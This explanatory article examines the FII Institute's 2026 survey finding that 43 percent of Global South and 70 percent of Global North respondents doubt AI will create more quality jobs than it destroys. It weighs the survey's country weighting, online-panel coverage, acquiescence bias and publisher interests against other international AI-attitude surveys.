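# The FII Institute's 2026 survey on AI and jobs in the Global South and Global North

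## The survey and what it found

The FII PRIORITY Compass is a yearly opinion survey by the Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute, a non-profit foundation in Riyadh that runs investment conferences and publishes research. Adults in 32 countries answer questions on the cost of living, health, energy, politics and technology. The institute compares two groups of countries, which it calls the Global North and the Global South.

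The survey's fifth edition came out in October 2026. It found that 43 percent of respondents in the Global South and 70 percent in the Global North doubted that artificial intelligence (AI) will create more quality jobs than it destroys. The most hopeful region was the Middle East and North Africa (MENA), where about 66 percent believed it will, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026). Both the hopeful and the doubtful groups strongly favoured regulating AI.

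The two groups are therefore 27 percentage points apart, with the Global South more hopeful. The gap could reflect the survey's method, the kinds of work people do, or their general feelings about technology and the future. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of who ran the survey, which countries it covered and exactly what people agreed or disagreed with. The 2026 edition's wording, answer options, sample size, fieldwork dates and country-by-country results on jobs are unconfirmed. The best guide to all of these is the full report on the previous year's edition, the FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass* (2025).

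### The institute and its survey

The institute takes its name from the Future Investment Initiative, a conference held in Riyadh each October. In the press release behind Zawya's *AI is rewriting the growth model for EMDEs* (2026), it calls itself a global non-profit foundation with an investment arm. The release announced a study of AI, growth and jobs in emerging markets and developing economies (EMDEs), written by the economist Jeffrey Sachs for a series the institute runs with a centre at Columbia University. The institute therefore publishes arguments about AI and work as well as polls. Its chief executive by July 2026 was Princess Maha bint Mishari, whom the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah quoted in *الرياض تستضيف النسخة العاشرة من مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار في أكتوبر* (2026).

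It is harder to establish who pays for the survey. The 2025 report mentions members and partners, with a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily represent their views, but it does not list funders or state who paid for the fieldwork. The publisher's home country, Saudi Arabia, is also one of the 32 countries surveyed, and it does well in the results. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مؤشر "أولويات مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار"* (2026) reports that 83 percent of Saudi respondents in 2026 trusted their government in a crisis, the highest share in any country. None of this is evidence that anyone altered the figures, and the gap on jobs does not obviously flatter Saudi Arabia in particular, but it is a reason to want the questionnaire and country tables made public.

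The institute first ran the Compass in 2022 and has usually timed the results for its conference. The 2023 edition, whose main themes were the cost of living and loneliness, came out during the seventh conference, according to AAP's *Global Survey Identifies Cost of Living, Loneliness, Technology, Climate Concerns Deepening*. In 2025 Richard Attias, then the acting chief executive, wrote in the foreword that the data would inform discussions at the ninth conference. The tenth was due to run from 26 to 29 October 2026, but on 20 October the institute postponed it to 2027, according to CNN Business Arabic's *مؤسسة مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار تؤجل مؤتمرها العاشر إلى عام 2027* (2026). Newspapers still published the 2026 survey results that week.

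The survey had grown by 2025, when it covered 61,316 people in 32 countries that hold about two-thirds of the world's population. The institute's web page with the press release *Global Citizens Call for Action as Cost of Living Crisis Deepens* (2025) gives a figure of over 50,000 people in 24 countries, presumably from an earlier edition.

The institute worked with Ipsos, a large market research company based in France. According to the 2025 report, Ipsos helped develop the Compass, and the two organisations ran the survey together between 1 August and 5 September of that year. They interviewed adults online and set quotas for gender, age, occupation, region and urban or rural residence. Ipsos's experience as a pollster gives some assurance about the fieldwork, but the report does not make clear how the two divided the work, including who chose the statements and who wrote the commentary.

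Ipsos very probably ran the 2026 survey too. Euronews' *Ni las guerras ni la inmigración* (2026) describes an Ipsos study in 32 countries in which the cost of living was the top worry for the fifth year running. The pollster, the number of countries and the number of years all fit the Compass.

### Which countries count as North and South

In 2025 the survey's Global North group had 13 countries. Seven were European (France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The institute and Ipsos did 28,300 interviews in these countries.

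The survey included 33,016 interviews in 19 Global South countries: Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Ivory Coast, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, South Africa, Türkiye and Vietnam.

The institute classifies countries by their level of economic and industrial development, so Australia is in the North and Kazakhstan in the South. The Southern group is very mixed. It groups Saudi Arabia, a rich country by income per head, with Senegal and Kenya, and China with Ghana. The online samples in 13 of the 19 countries also lean towards urban, educated and better-off people, which considerably limits how far the result can be generalised.

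Each country counts equally in the Compass's global average, whatever its population. The jobs figures for 2025 bear this out. Agreement was 35 percent in the North and 58 percent in the South. Weighting those by the number of countries gives

(13 × 35 + 19 × 58) ÷ 32 = 48.7,

which rounds to the 49 percent in the report. Weighting by the number of interviews would give 47.4. The group figures appear to follow the same rule, and in that case "43 percent of respondents in the Global South" is shorthand for the mean of 19 national percentages. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, moves it no more than Senegal does.

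A change in the countries surveyed could therefore shift the results between editions even if nobody changed their mind. If a Northern country where 80 percent of respondents are doubtful replaced one where half are, the average across 13 equally weighted Northern countries would rise by 30 ÷ 13, or about 2.3 points. The 2026 edition again covered 32 countries, and Al-Eqtisadiah mentions Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Vietnam and China among them. The matching total does not guarantee that the countries are the same, though that is the natural assumption.

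In 2025 the Compass's MENA region consisted of Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The survey counted Türkiye as part of Asia and had no sample from the United Arab Emirates, Iraq, Algeria or Jordan. If the region included the same countries in 2026, its headline figure of 66 percent is an average of only three countries.

### The statement about jobs

Survey respondents say whether they agree or disagree with a statement about AI and jobs, rather than estimating how many jobs AI will create. In 2025 the statement, as printed in the report's chart, was "Generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys". Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code.

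The institute's commentary doesn't use this wording consistently. Its list of key findings for 2025 refers to AI creating "more jobs than it destroys" and omits "generative" and "quality", while a later passage uses "good jobs" instead. The 2025 chart already included the word "quality", but a reader who compares the short 2025 version with the 2026 result could easily conclude that the institute added it in between.

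If the word "quality" had been new, the comparison between the years would be nearly worthless. Someone who expects AI to bring plenty of work, most of it insecure and badly paid, can agree that AI will create more jobs than it destroys but disagree once the jobs have to be good ones. Adding the word would therefore increase doubt even if nobody's expectations had changed.

It is less certain whether the 2026 statement kept the word "generative". The National uses just "AI", but so does much of what the institute wrote about 2025. The difference could matter a little because the 2026 edition also asked about robots in the home and in elder care, and respondents thinking of robots may have different jobs in mind from those thinking of chatbots.

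People who disagreed with the statement may hold different opinions. Some may expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while others may expect many new jobs but few good ones, or little change in either direction. Others may have no real view and lean towards caution. The share of people in the North who expect AI to shrink employment could therefore be well below the 70 percent who disagreed. The statement also doesn't specify a time or place, so a respondent in Nairobi may be thinking about Kenya over the next five years, and one in Berlin about the whole world by 2050.

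The 2025 report gives no figures for people with no opinion on its AI statements. Agreement and disagreement add up to 100 percent on every one, allowing for rounding, so either respondents had no third option or the institute left such answers out of the percentages. Elsewhere, the report leaves room for a third answer. On whether governments should spend more on long-term challenges even if that adds to public debt, 68 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed, which leaves 8 percent unaccounted for (11 percent in the North and 5 percent in the South).

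### From 2025 to 2026

In 2025, 58 percent of respondents in the South agreed with the statement about jobs and 42 percent disagreed. In the North, 35 percent agreed and 65 percent disagreed. In 2026, 43 percent disagreed in the South and 70 percent in the North. If the two answers again add up to 100 percent, agreement fell to 57 percent in the South and 30 percent in the North, and the gap between the regions grew from 23 points to 27.

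The gap widened because doubt rose by five points in the Global North. Doubt rose by one point in the Global South, which on its own would have narrowed the gap slightly. These figures give no evidence that the Global South became more hopeful about AI and jobs over the year.

The gap grew by four points in the published figures, but each percentage can be off by up to half a point because of rounding, so the true growth is between two and six points. The South's one-point rise could be entirely due to rounding. The North's rise was at least four points even after allowing for rounding, though a change in the list of countries could account for part of it.

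A "don't know" option would cause a bigger problem. If the 2026 questionnaire had one, and people used it as often as the 2025 respondents gave neither a yes nor a no to the public debt question, agreement would be 19 percent instead of 30 in the North and 52 instead of 57 in the South. The gap in belief would be 33 points, while the gap in doubt would stay at 27. The comparison of doubt with the year before would also be less reliable. Some people who had to choose in 2025 and chose "disagree" could have answered "don't know" in 2026, so the published rise in Northern doubt would understate the real one. The reported doubt figures of 43 and 70 percent would still be accurate for 2026, but the claim that the gap is widening might need revising.

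Al-Eqtisadiah prints several other global averages for 2026, and they are very close to those of 2025, which is some indirect evidence that the two editions are comparable. The share of people who think their own life is going in the right direction fell from 76 percent to 75. The share who expect life in their country to be better in the future fell from 49 to 47, and the share who call social cohesion in their country good fell from 70 to 69. These averages would probably have changed more if the survey had used a new set of countries or a new way of recruiting people.

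The same calculation as before, assuming the same 13 and 19 countries and no third answer, gives a global average of about 46 percent agreeing with the statement about jobs, down from 49. This drop is slightly larger than the others, probably because one group moved five points. With only two figures to compare, it would be rash to call it a trend. The 2025 report compares many of its results with figures from 2022 or 2024, but it gives no earlier figure for the statement about jobs.

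In the Global South, 43 percent of respondents doubted the statement in 2026, compared with 42 percent in 2025. The level matters more than the change, because the usual summary that the Global South is "more optimistic" is true of the averages but hides this large minority. Suppose we draw one respondent at random from each group in 2026 and count everyone who did not doubt the statement as agreeing with it. The most likely outcome, at 47 percent, is that they give the same answer, even though most Southerners are hopeful and most Northerners are doubtful. The chance of a hopeful Southerner and a doubtful Northerner is 0.57 × 0.70, or 40 percent, and the chance of the reverse is 13 percent.

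Age divided people almost as much as geography did. In 2025, 55 percent of respondents under 35 agreed that AI would create more quality jobs than it destroyed, compared with 36 percent of those over 65. This gap was 19 points, while the gap between the Global South and Global North was 23. The report does not break down age within each group of countries, so readers cannot tell how much the two gaps overlap.

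### What else people thought of AI in 2025

The chapter on AI in the 2025 report puts the jobs result next to several others. Four of them, as percentages agreeing with each statement, are these:

| Statement (2025) | All | Global North | Global South | South minus North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 49 | 35 | 58 | +23 |
| AI has had a positive impact on my everyday life | 61 | 47 | 71 | +24 |
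| I am confident automation or AI will not replace my job | 64 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| AI tools are a threat to society | 54 | 55 | 53 | −2 |

The gap between North and South on everyday life was nearly the same as on jobs. China, Nigeria and Kenya were the most positive countries, each at 86 percent, and France was the least positive, at 31 percent. In the North, 53 percent of people disagreed that AI had done them any good. The 2026 average for all countries was 60 percent, down one point, with Saudi Arabia at 72 percent, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The age gap was wider than on jobs. In 2025, 70 percent of people under 35 reported a positive effect, compared with 42 percent of those over 65.

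The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size when people think about their own jobs. In the North, 65 percent doubted that AI will bring more good jobs than it destroys, but 60 percent were confident that neither automation nor AI would replace them. If the same people answered both statements, at least 25 percent of Northern respondents (60 + 65 − 100) must have held both views. That minimum would shift somewhat if retired people answered one statement and skipped the other, but the report doesn't include that detail.

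As expected, worry was greatest in a Northern country, South Korea, where 58 percent were not confident about their own job, and least in a Southern one, Indonesia, at 20 percent. But the averages of the two groups are only six points apart, so the results for individual countries probably overlap a good deal. Many people in the North who have doubts about AI and jobs are more worried about the economy or other people's work than about being laid off themselves.

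Small majorities in both the South and the North thought that AI tools are a threat to society, and the two shares were within two percentage points of each other. At least 24 percent of Southern respondents must have agreed both that AI improves their daily lives and that it is a threat, by the same arithmetic as before.

Country extremes for the threat question are a problem. The report names the United Kingdom and South Africa as the most likely to see AI tools as a threat, at 82 percent, and Japan (51 percent) and China (55 percent) as the least likely. Those numbers cannot belong to this question. If Japan was lowest at 51 and China next at 55, the other 28 countries besides the two at the top must each have been at 55 or more. The average could then be no lower than

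(51 + 55 + 2 × 82 + 28 × 55) ÷ 32 = 56.6,

and the report's average is 54. The figures probably come from a neighbouring question, on whether big technology companies have too much power compared with governments, where the average was 73 percent. So there are no usable extremes for the threat question, and nobody should quote Britain as a country where four in five people see AI as a threat on the strength of this report. The chart for the jobs statement has a slip of its own, a heading about AI and education. The group figures for jobs are the same in the chart and in the text, so the mistake there seems to be confined to the heading.

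The chapter also reports two worries about AI that were common in the South. There, 64 percent of respondents thought that AI-made disinformation or "deepfakes" (fabricated video or audio of real people) could topple governments, compared with 69 percent in the North. In the South 79 percent expected AI in education to widen the digital divide in favour of students with better access to technology, compared with 73 percent in the North.

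## How far the result depends on who was asked and how

The 27-point gap between the Global South and Global North averages is too large to be explained by chance. The institute and Ipsos surveyed 61,200 adults in 32 countries in 2026, or about 1,900 per country, according to Al-Madina's *61,200 بالغ في 32 دولة يؤكدون* (2026). With random samples of that size, chance would change the difference between the two averages by less than a point either way.

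If the 2026 survey kept the 2025 design, however, its samples were not random, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative. If online interviews reach nearly everyone in Sweden but mainly city graduates in Kenya, the survey compares Sweden's public with Kenya's middle class. If people in some countries also tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them, a hopeful statement about jobs will look more popular there than it is. These effects may well have produced part of the 27-point gap, but explaining all of it this way takes rather extreme assumptions.

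### The claim to approximate world opinion

The FII Institute argues in its 2025 report that the survey "provides a good approximation of public opinion at the global level" because the 32 countries hold 66 percent of the world's population. The institute says it chose the countries to represent the world's geographic and socio-economic diversity.

The survey's design has some strengths. Ipsos asked people in all 32 countries the same questions within five weeks, and six of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. It also set quotas, or targets for how many people of each kind to interview. If half of a country's adults are women, for example, the pollster stops recruiting women once they fill half the places.

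The conclusion doesn't follow from the 66 percent figure, which counts everyone who lives in the 32 countries, including people whom an online survey could never have reached. The figure would be the same if the survey had interviewed only one person in each country.

The web page for the FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025 Full Report* (2025) presents the respondents as "representing two-thirds of humanity". Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) describes its own sample more modestly, as 23,642 "online adults under the age of 75" in 30 countries. In *Capital must heed the street* (2026), the institute's chief executive, Princess Maha Al-Saud, introduces the 2026 results by saying that some of the most important signals come from "ordinary people". Al-Madina reports that she also wants investors and policymakers to use the survey as a basic reference, so it matters whose opinions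 it contains.

The 2025 report prints two useful caveats beside its claim, but both contain mistakes. One is that the survey left out the least developed countries because so few people there are online. The other is that 13 of the Southern samples are not nationally representative.

The survey's "Global South" is mostly middle-income countries, and the survey had no respondents in Bangladesh, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It did include Senegal, which is on the United Nations' list of least developed countries and is not due to leave it until 2029. The statement that the survey covered none of the least developed countries is therefore wrong by the usual definition.

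The list of 13 countries is odder. The report includes Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan because of "lower internet penetration", although well over nine in ten people in both countries use the internet. It omits Nigeria and Ivory Coast, where the share is far lower. The samples in the six unlisted countries (Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Türkiye) may therefore not be sound.

The institute defends the 13 samples as representing an important and emerging middle class. That group is worth studying, but it isn't the public of those countries, and the headline figure of 43 percent appears without that qualification.

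### The people online panels miss

Pollsters usually do online surveys through panels of people who have signed up to answer questions. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 68 percent of the world's people used the internet in 2024. The figure was 93 percent in high-income countries and 38 percent in Africa. Worldwide, 83 percent of people in towns and cities were online, compared with 48 percent in rural areas.

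Quotas can't fully correct this. A quota for rural residents fills up with those who are online, and they are likely to be younger and richer than their neighbours. The 2025 quotas covered occupation, which helps a little, but not income or education.

How much could the missing people matter? Suppose the panels can reach a share *c* of Southern adults, that 43 percent of those people doubt AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys, and that a share *x* of everyone else does. Doubt in the whole Southern population is then

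0.43*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*.

For the South to match the North's 70 percent, *x* would have to be

(0.70 − 0.43*c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

If panels reach 40 percent of Southern adults, 88 percent of the people outside them would have to be doubters to close the gap. That is about twice the share inside the panels and much higher than the share among Northerners. If panels reach 70 percent, the formula gives 133 percent, which is impossible. If they reach more than about 53 percent, the gap would remain even if everyone they missed was a doubter.

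Halving the gap is much easier. The shares in the first column of this table are illustrative and do not come from the survey.

| Southern adults the panels can reach | Doubt among the rest needed to close the gap | Doubt among the rest needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 66% |
| 50% | 97% | 70% |
| 60% | impossible | 77% |
| 70% | impossible | 88% |

Internet use in the 19 Southern countries ranges from nearly everyone in Saudi Arabia to well under half of people in Kenya. Because each country counts equally, the relevant figure is a simple average of the national rates, which is probably nearer 70 percent than 40. At that level, lack of internet access cannot explain the whole gap.

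The calculation treats the South as one population. If the least connected countries are also the most hopeful, the cut-off rises somewhat, and they may be, since Nigeria and Kenya were among the most positive countries about AI in daily life in 2025. A more serious problem is that most internet users, in the North as well as the South, never join a survey panel. Those who do are almost by definition comfortable with technology, which matters more for a question about AI than for one about food prices. If "reach" means only the people who would sign up, *c* is small everywhere and the bounds are too wide to be useful. Readers then have to trust that panel members resemble other internet users, and they have less reason to do so in countries where the panels lean towards the well-off.

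The 2025 results hint at how the people missing from the samples would have changed the figures. Among respondents who could save regularly, 60 percent thought their country was heading in the right direction, compared with 41 percent of those living beyond their means. Better-off people may also be more hopeful about AI and jobs, in which case the Southern samples overstate how hopeful people there are.

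Suppose, for illustration, that doubt about jobs is 19 points higher among the Southerners the panels miss than among those they reach, the same as the difference between savers and overspenders. Doubt among those missed would then be 62 percent. If the panels reach 40 percent of adults, overall doubt in the South would rise from 43 percent to about 54 percent, and the gap with the North would fall to 16 points. If they reach 70 percent, doubt would be about 49 percent and the gap 21 points. Both corrections are large, but they leave a clear difference between South and North.

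The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Poor and rural people are less likely to work in offices, where chatbots are most useful, and may feel that AI has little to do with their work. Many would have no opinion about AI. The institute could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the jobs result by education and income within each Southern country. If people with little schooling turned out to be as hopeful as graduates, there would be much less reason to worry about coverage.

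The samples also differ in age, because Southern populations are younger. If a quarter of each Southern sample were under-35s where the Northern samples had over-65s, the 19-point age gap on jobs in 2025 would raise Southern agreement by only about 5 points (0.25 × 19). That probably overstates the effect of age, since the young respondents were also more likely to be Southerners. The age difference reflects the real populations, so unlike the coverage problem, it isn't a flaw in the survey. But it means a Kenyan and a German of the same age may differ less than the headline suggests.

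### What country averages hide

An average that counts every country equally can be far from the share of people who hold a view. Take an invented case with just two countries, India, with about 1,450 million people, and Senegal, with about 19 million. If 30 percent of Indians and 70 percent of Senegalese doubt the statement, the country average is 50 percent. The share of all the people in the two countries who doubt it is

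(1,450 × 30 + 19 × 70) ÷ 1,469 = 30.5 percent.

Swap the two countries' answers and the country average is still 50, while the share of people rises to 69.5.

Both methods are reasonable. A country average describes the typical country, whereas a figure weighted by population would mostly describe India and China, which together have nearly two-thirds of the population of the 19 Southern countries.

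The survey counts Senegal as much as India, but weighting countries by population might well widen the gap between South and North. In 2025, China's figure on AI in everyday life was 86 percent, 15 points above the Southern average. Indian respondents were also hopeful on several general questions, and 68 percent thought the world was heading in the right direction. The effect of weighting on the jobs result is still a guess, because the 2025 report doesn't give either country's answer on jobs.

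Averages also don't show how much countries within a group differ. An average of 43 percent doubt across 19 Southern countries could mean that all 19 are at 43 percent, or that nine are at 60 percent and ten at 28 percent. In the second case, a majority would be doubtful in nearly half of the Southern countries, and "the hopeful South" would be a poor description.

The choice of countries has changed too. The FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2024* (2024) reports 50,700 respondents in 24 countries, eight fewer countries than in 2025. The 2025 report still charts the years from 2022 as a single series, in which the gap between South and North on whether one's own country is heading in the right direction was 27 points in 2022, 12 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. Some of this movement was no doubt real, and some may have come from the changing list of countries. Since a gap in this survey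 can change by 15 points between editions, growth from 23 to 27 points on the jobs question is small by comparison.

### Whether North and South are the right groups

Saudi Arabia is the clear outlier in the Southern group. In 2025, it was the only one of the group's 19 countries that the World Bank classed as high-income.

Pollsters can group countries differently. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026), a 37-country Pew Research Center study, compares high-income with middle-income countries. Grouping by income is at least explicit, and it would put Saudi Arabia with Germany and Japan.

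Moving it would change the Compass result only modestly. The Saudi figure on jobs for 2026 is unconfirmed, but the regional average of about 66 percent belief leaves room for at most 34 percent doubt. If Saudi doubt was also 34 percent, the Southern average without Saudi Arabia would be

(19 × 43 − 34) ÷ 18 = 43.5,

and the Northern average with it would be

(13 × 70 + 34) ÷ 14 = 67.4.

The gap would shrink from 27 points to about 24. Whatever Saudis answered, it would stay between 20 and 32.

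On other AI questions, Saudi answers are fairly close to those from the South. In 2026, 72 percent of Saudi respondents thought AI had improved their daily lives, about the same as the Southern average a year earlier. The same share would pay for training in AI, compared with 57 percent worldwide, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. It would be circular to class Saudi Arabia as Southern because of these answers, since the grouping is supposed to help explain them. But the Saudi figures do suggest that national income does not fully explain attitudes to AI.

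Türkiye is in the Southern group but does not fit it well. In 2025 only 25 percent of its respondents thought their country was heading in the right direction, below the Northern average of 35 percent. Only 32 percent thought hard work was likely to move a person up in society, a lower share than in Japan.

South America also fits the division badly. In 2025 the institute asked whether people were optimistic about innovation and technology improving living conditions. In Africa 73 percent were, and in the Middle East and North Africa 70 percent. South America (Argentina, Brazil and Colombia) was at 50 percent, close to North America at 48 and Oceania at 44. Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea as well as China and India, was at 56, and Europe was lowest at 36. On that question it would be more informative to contrast Africa and the Middle East with Europe, with the other regions in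 between. The institute may have regional figures on jobs that show the same pattern, and if so, "North" and "South" describe it only roughly.

### The habit of agreeing

Respondents answer the jobs question by accepting or rejecting a statement, so the result is open to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They can do this out of politeness, deference to whoever wrote the question, or haste. Online surveys have no interviewer to please, which probably reduces agreement out of politeness but not out of haste.

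The habit matters here because it varies between countries. Anne-Wil Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), a study of 26 countries, found major differences in such habits and linked them to national traits such as collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy. Both traits are common in the countries of the Southern group, so the habit may not be equally strong in both groups.

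Acquiescence could explain part of the gap on jobs even though Southern respondents were no more likely than Northern ones to agree that AI tools are a threat to society (53 and 55 percent in 2025). Suppose a fifth of Southern respondents agree with any statement and nobody in the North does. Of the 58 percent in the South who were hopeful about jobs in 2025, 20 points would come from this habit. The other 38 points would come from the remaining 80 percent of respondents, so 47.5 percent of them (38 ÷ 80) would really be hopeful. The gap on jobs would fall from 23 points to 12.5. By the same calculation, about 41 percent ((53 − 20) ÷ 80) would really see AI tools as a threat. Southerners could therefore be much less afraid of AI than Northerners, with the habit of agreeing raising their answers to about the same level.

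Automatic agreement explains the entire gap less easily. About 35 percent of Southern respondents would have to agree automatically, and then only 27 percent of the others would see AI as a threat, half the Northern share. The North–South difference on jobs would disappear, but an equally large difference on fear would replace it. If the two publics held identical views on both statements and differed only in how often they agreed automatically, about 71 percent of Southerners would have called AI a threat, compared with the 53 percent who did.

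Comparing hopeful and fearful statements gives a rough estimate of how much a general tendency to agree contributes. In 2025, Southern agreement was on average 23.5 points higher than Northern agreement on two hopeful statements (about jobs and everyday life) and 3.5 points lower on two fearful ones (about AI as a threat and deepfakes toppling governments). A tendency to agree raises agreement with all four, while a more hopeful attitude raises it for the hopeful pair and lowers it for the fearful pair. If the two pairs were exact opposites, the tendency to agree would account for 10 points of the 23.5-point gap, (23.5 − 3.5) ÷ 2, and the attitude for the other 13.5.

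The pairs are not exact opposites, however, since a person can find a chatbot useful and also worry about fake videos. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that the same people often feel both excited and nervous about AI. Some of those 10 points may therefore reflect real mixed feelings, and the estimate shows only that the habit could plausibly account for a substantial minority of the gap.

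The Compass also asks questions that do not use the agree-or-disagree format, and these give better evidence that the difference is real. In 2025, respondents had to choose between saying that life in their country was better before and that it will be better in the future. In the South 59 percent chose the future, compared with 35 percent in the North. Asked about the direction of the world, 50 percent in the South and 19 percent in the North said it was going in the right direction rather than on the wrong track. These gaps of 24 and 31 points are as large as the one on jobs. Both questions concern general outlook rather than AI, but the results make it unlikely that Southern optimism in this survey is just a side effect of the agree-or-disagree format.

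Some respondents may also have answered cautiously because they didn't trust an online survey to keep their answers private. The countries most satisfied with their own direction in 2025 were China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where the governments promote AI and criticizing them publicly can be risky. But 75 percent of Southern respondents said they were dissatisfied with the level of corruption in their country, compared with 64 percent in the North, and corruption is surely a more dangerous subject than AI's effect on jobs.

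Ipsos could test for acquiescence cheaply by showing half of the respondents the present statement and the other half its reverse, that AI will destroy more quality jobs than it creates. If people in a country have a strong habit of agreeing with survey statements, both versions will get high agreement there.

### The publisher's interest

The FII Institute has a stake in how people see AI in the Global South. In October 2025 it published *Rebalancing Intelligence*, which urges investors to put more money into AI there. The institute's web page also says that "now is the time to invest". According to the report, the Global South had received $12.1 billion in AI funding despite having more than 23,000 AI startups, while the Global North had received $108.3 billion. The report also says that 87 percent of investors plan to increase their AI investments in the Global South within two years,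 and that generative AI could unlock $10.3 trillion in value there by 2038.

The institute produced the survey with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services, and launched it at its Riyadh conference, according to Financial Nigeria's *AI investment to pivot to Global South, global investors say*. The 2025 Compass came out the same week. The institute has since promoted Sachs in *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies*, suggesting that AI could become the most powerful driver of job creation in emerging markets. A survey in which the Southern public expects good jobs from AI helps this sales pitch.

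The institute also seeks publicity in the United States. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, firms that do certain publicity work for foreign clients must register with the Department of Justice and file copies of what they send out. A filing by Prosek Partners (2026), a communications firm, contains emails offering reporters an early look at an institute study of AI and American graduates. Another shows the firm pitching stories about the institute's Miami summit and investment between North and South. An October 2024 filing under the same registration number, with material from the FII Institute (2024), includes emails offering journalists the 2024 Compass before its release.

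These filings contain nothing to suggest that anyone tampered with survey answers. The law requires the disclosure, and sending reporters a study in advance is routine. The summary of the study of American graduates describes growing pressure on entry-level professional jobs and a more precarious future for college-educated workers. That may be a sign that the institute doesn't suppress bad news about AI, but bad news about jobs in the United States is also consistent with a campaign to send capital elsewhere. The filings don't settle which reading is right.

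Ipsos's role makes tampering unlikely, because the company is publicly listed and has thousands of clients and a reputation to protect. The institute printed the caveats about its samples on the same page as its boldest claim. It also published results that an AI investor is unlikely to welcome, including that 78 percent of Southern respondents expect big technology companies to put profit before safety when they invest in AI.

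The publisher's interest is more likely to show in what it asked and emphasised. The survey words its jobs statement only in a hopeful form, the report compares North with South far more often than it compares regions or income groups, and the institute's publicity tends to leave out the caveats.

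## Whether other surveys find the same divide

Other online surveys also find that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones, though the gap is usually smaller than the Compass's 27 points. But when the Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in nine of the Compass's Southern countries, their general feelings about AI were almost the same as in the North.

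These results are easier to compare if three questions are kept separate: whether AI is good on the whole, whether it will help or threaten the respondent's own job, and whether it will create more jobs than it destroys. The answers can differ a lot. In the 2025 Compass, for example, the gap was 24 points on AI in everyday life but only 6 on people's own jobs.

### Whether AI is good on the whole

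The closest comparison is Ipsos's yearly survey of attitudes to AI, which in 2026 also covered 32 countries. Nearly as many people were excited about AI as were nervous about it. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. This broadly matches the Compass, but it is weaker support than it looks because Ipsos also helps run the Compass. Ipsos does most of its interviews for both surveys online, so any bias in its panels would probably affect both.

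Ipsos also reports that attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. This is another reason not to read much into the four-point growth in the Compass gap over a year.

In a survey of 21 countries for Google, published in January 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that people were excited about many uses of AI but uncertain how it would affect the workplace. Respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google sells AI, and in 20 of the 21 countries, over half of respondents had used AI in the previous year.

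The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive balance, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The five most negative countries are all in the Compass's North, and the four most positive are all in its South.

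A University of Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measures the size of the divide. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded the study, but the university team did the research independently. The team surveyed about 1,000 people per country through online panels and matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender and region.

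The team compared 17 emerging economies with 30 advanced ones, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. In the emerging economies, 57 percent of people trusted AI systems and 84 percent accepted the use of AI, compared with 39 and 65 percent in the advanced ones. These gaps of 18 points in trust and 19 in acceptance are somewhat smaller than the Compass's gap on everyday life.

Half of the Melbourne respondents had a university education, and the team found that graduates trust AI more than other people do. In countries where few adults have degrees, a sample like this could easily overstate trust.

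Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by a Stanford University institute, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, with lower expectations in North America and Europe. The relevant chapter draws on the Ipsos, Pew and Melbourne surveys, so it is not a separate confirmation.

### Jobs in general and people's own jobs

The Melbourne team also asked employees a question very similar to the Compass's question about jobs. According to People Matters' *Gulf nations lead in AI trust, adoption and digital literacy*, 39 percent of employees in emerging economies believed that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 23 percent in advanced economies. This 16-point gap is in the same direction as the 23-point gap the Compass found later in 2025, but smaller.

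Some of the difference could come from how the two studies group countries. The Melbourne team counted Hungary, Poland and Romania as emerging economies, while the Compass puts Poland in the North. Suppose employees in all three were only as hopeful as those in the average advanced economy. If each country counts equally, the other 14 emerging economies would then average

(17 × 39 − 3 × 23) ÷ 14 = 42.4 percent,

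and the gap would be about 19 points.

The two surveys differ more in how many people were hopeful than in the size of the gap between the two groups of countries. A majority of the Compass's Southern respondents were hopeful about jobs, but only two in five employees in the Melbourne study's emerging economies were. The wording doesn't explain this, because the Melbourne question left out the word "quality", and that should have made it easier to agree with.

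The option of a middle answer may explain it better. The two group figures imply that about 29 percent of employees across all 47 countries expected more jobs, again counting countries equally. People Matters reports that 50 percent expected losses rather than gains. If both figures come from the same question, about a fifth of employees took neither side, an option the 2025 Compass apparently didn't offer. Some of the Compass's hopeful majority may therefore have had no firm view and leaned towards yes.

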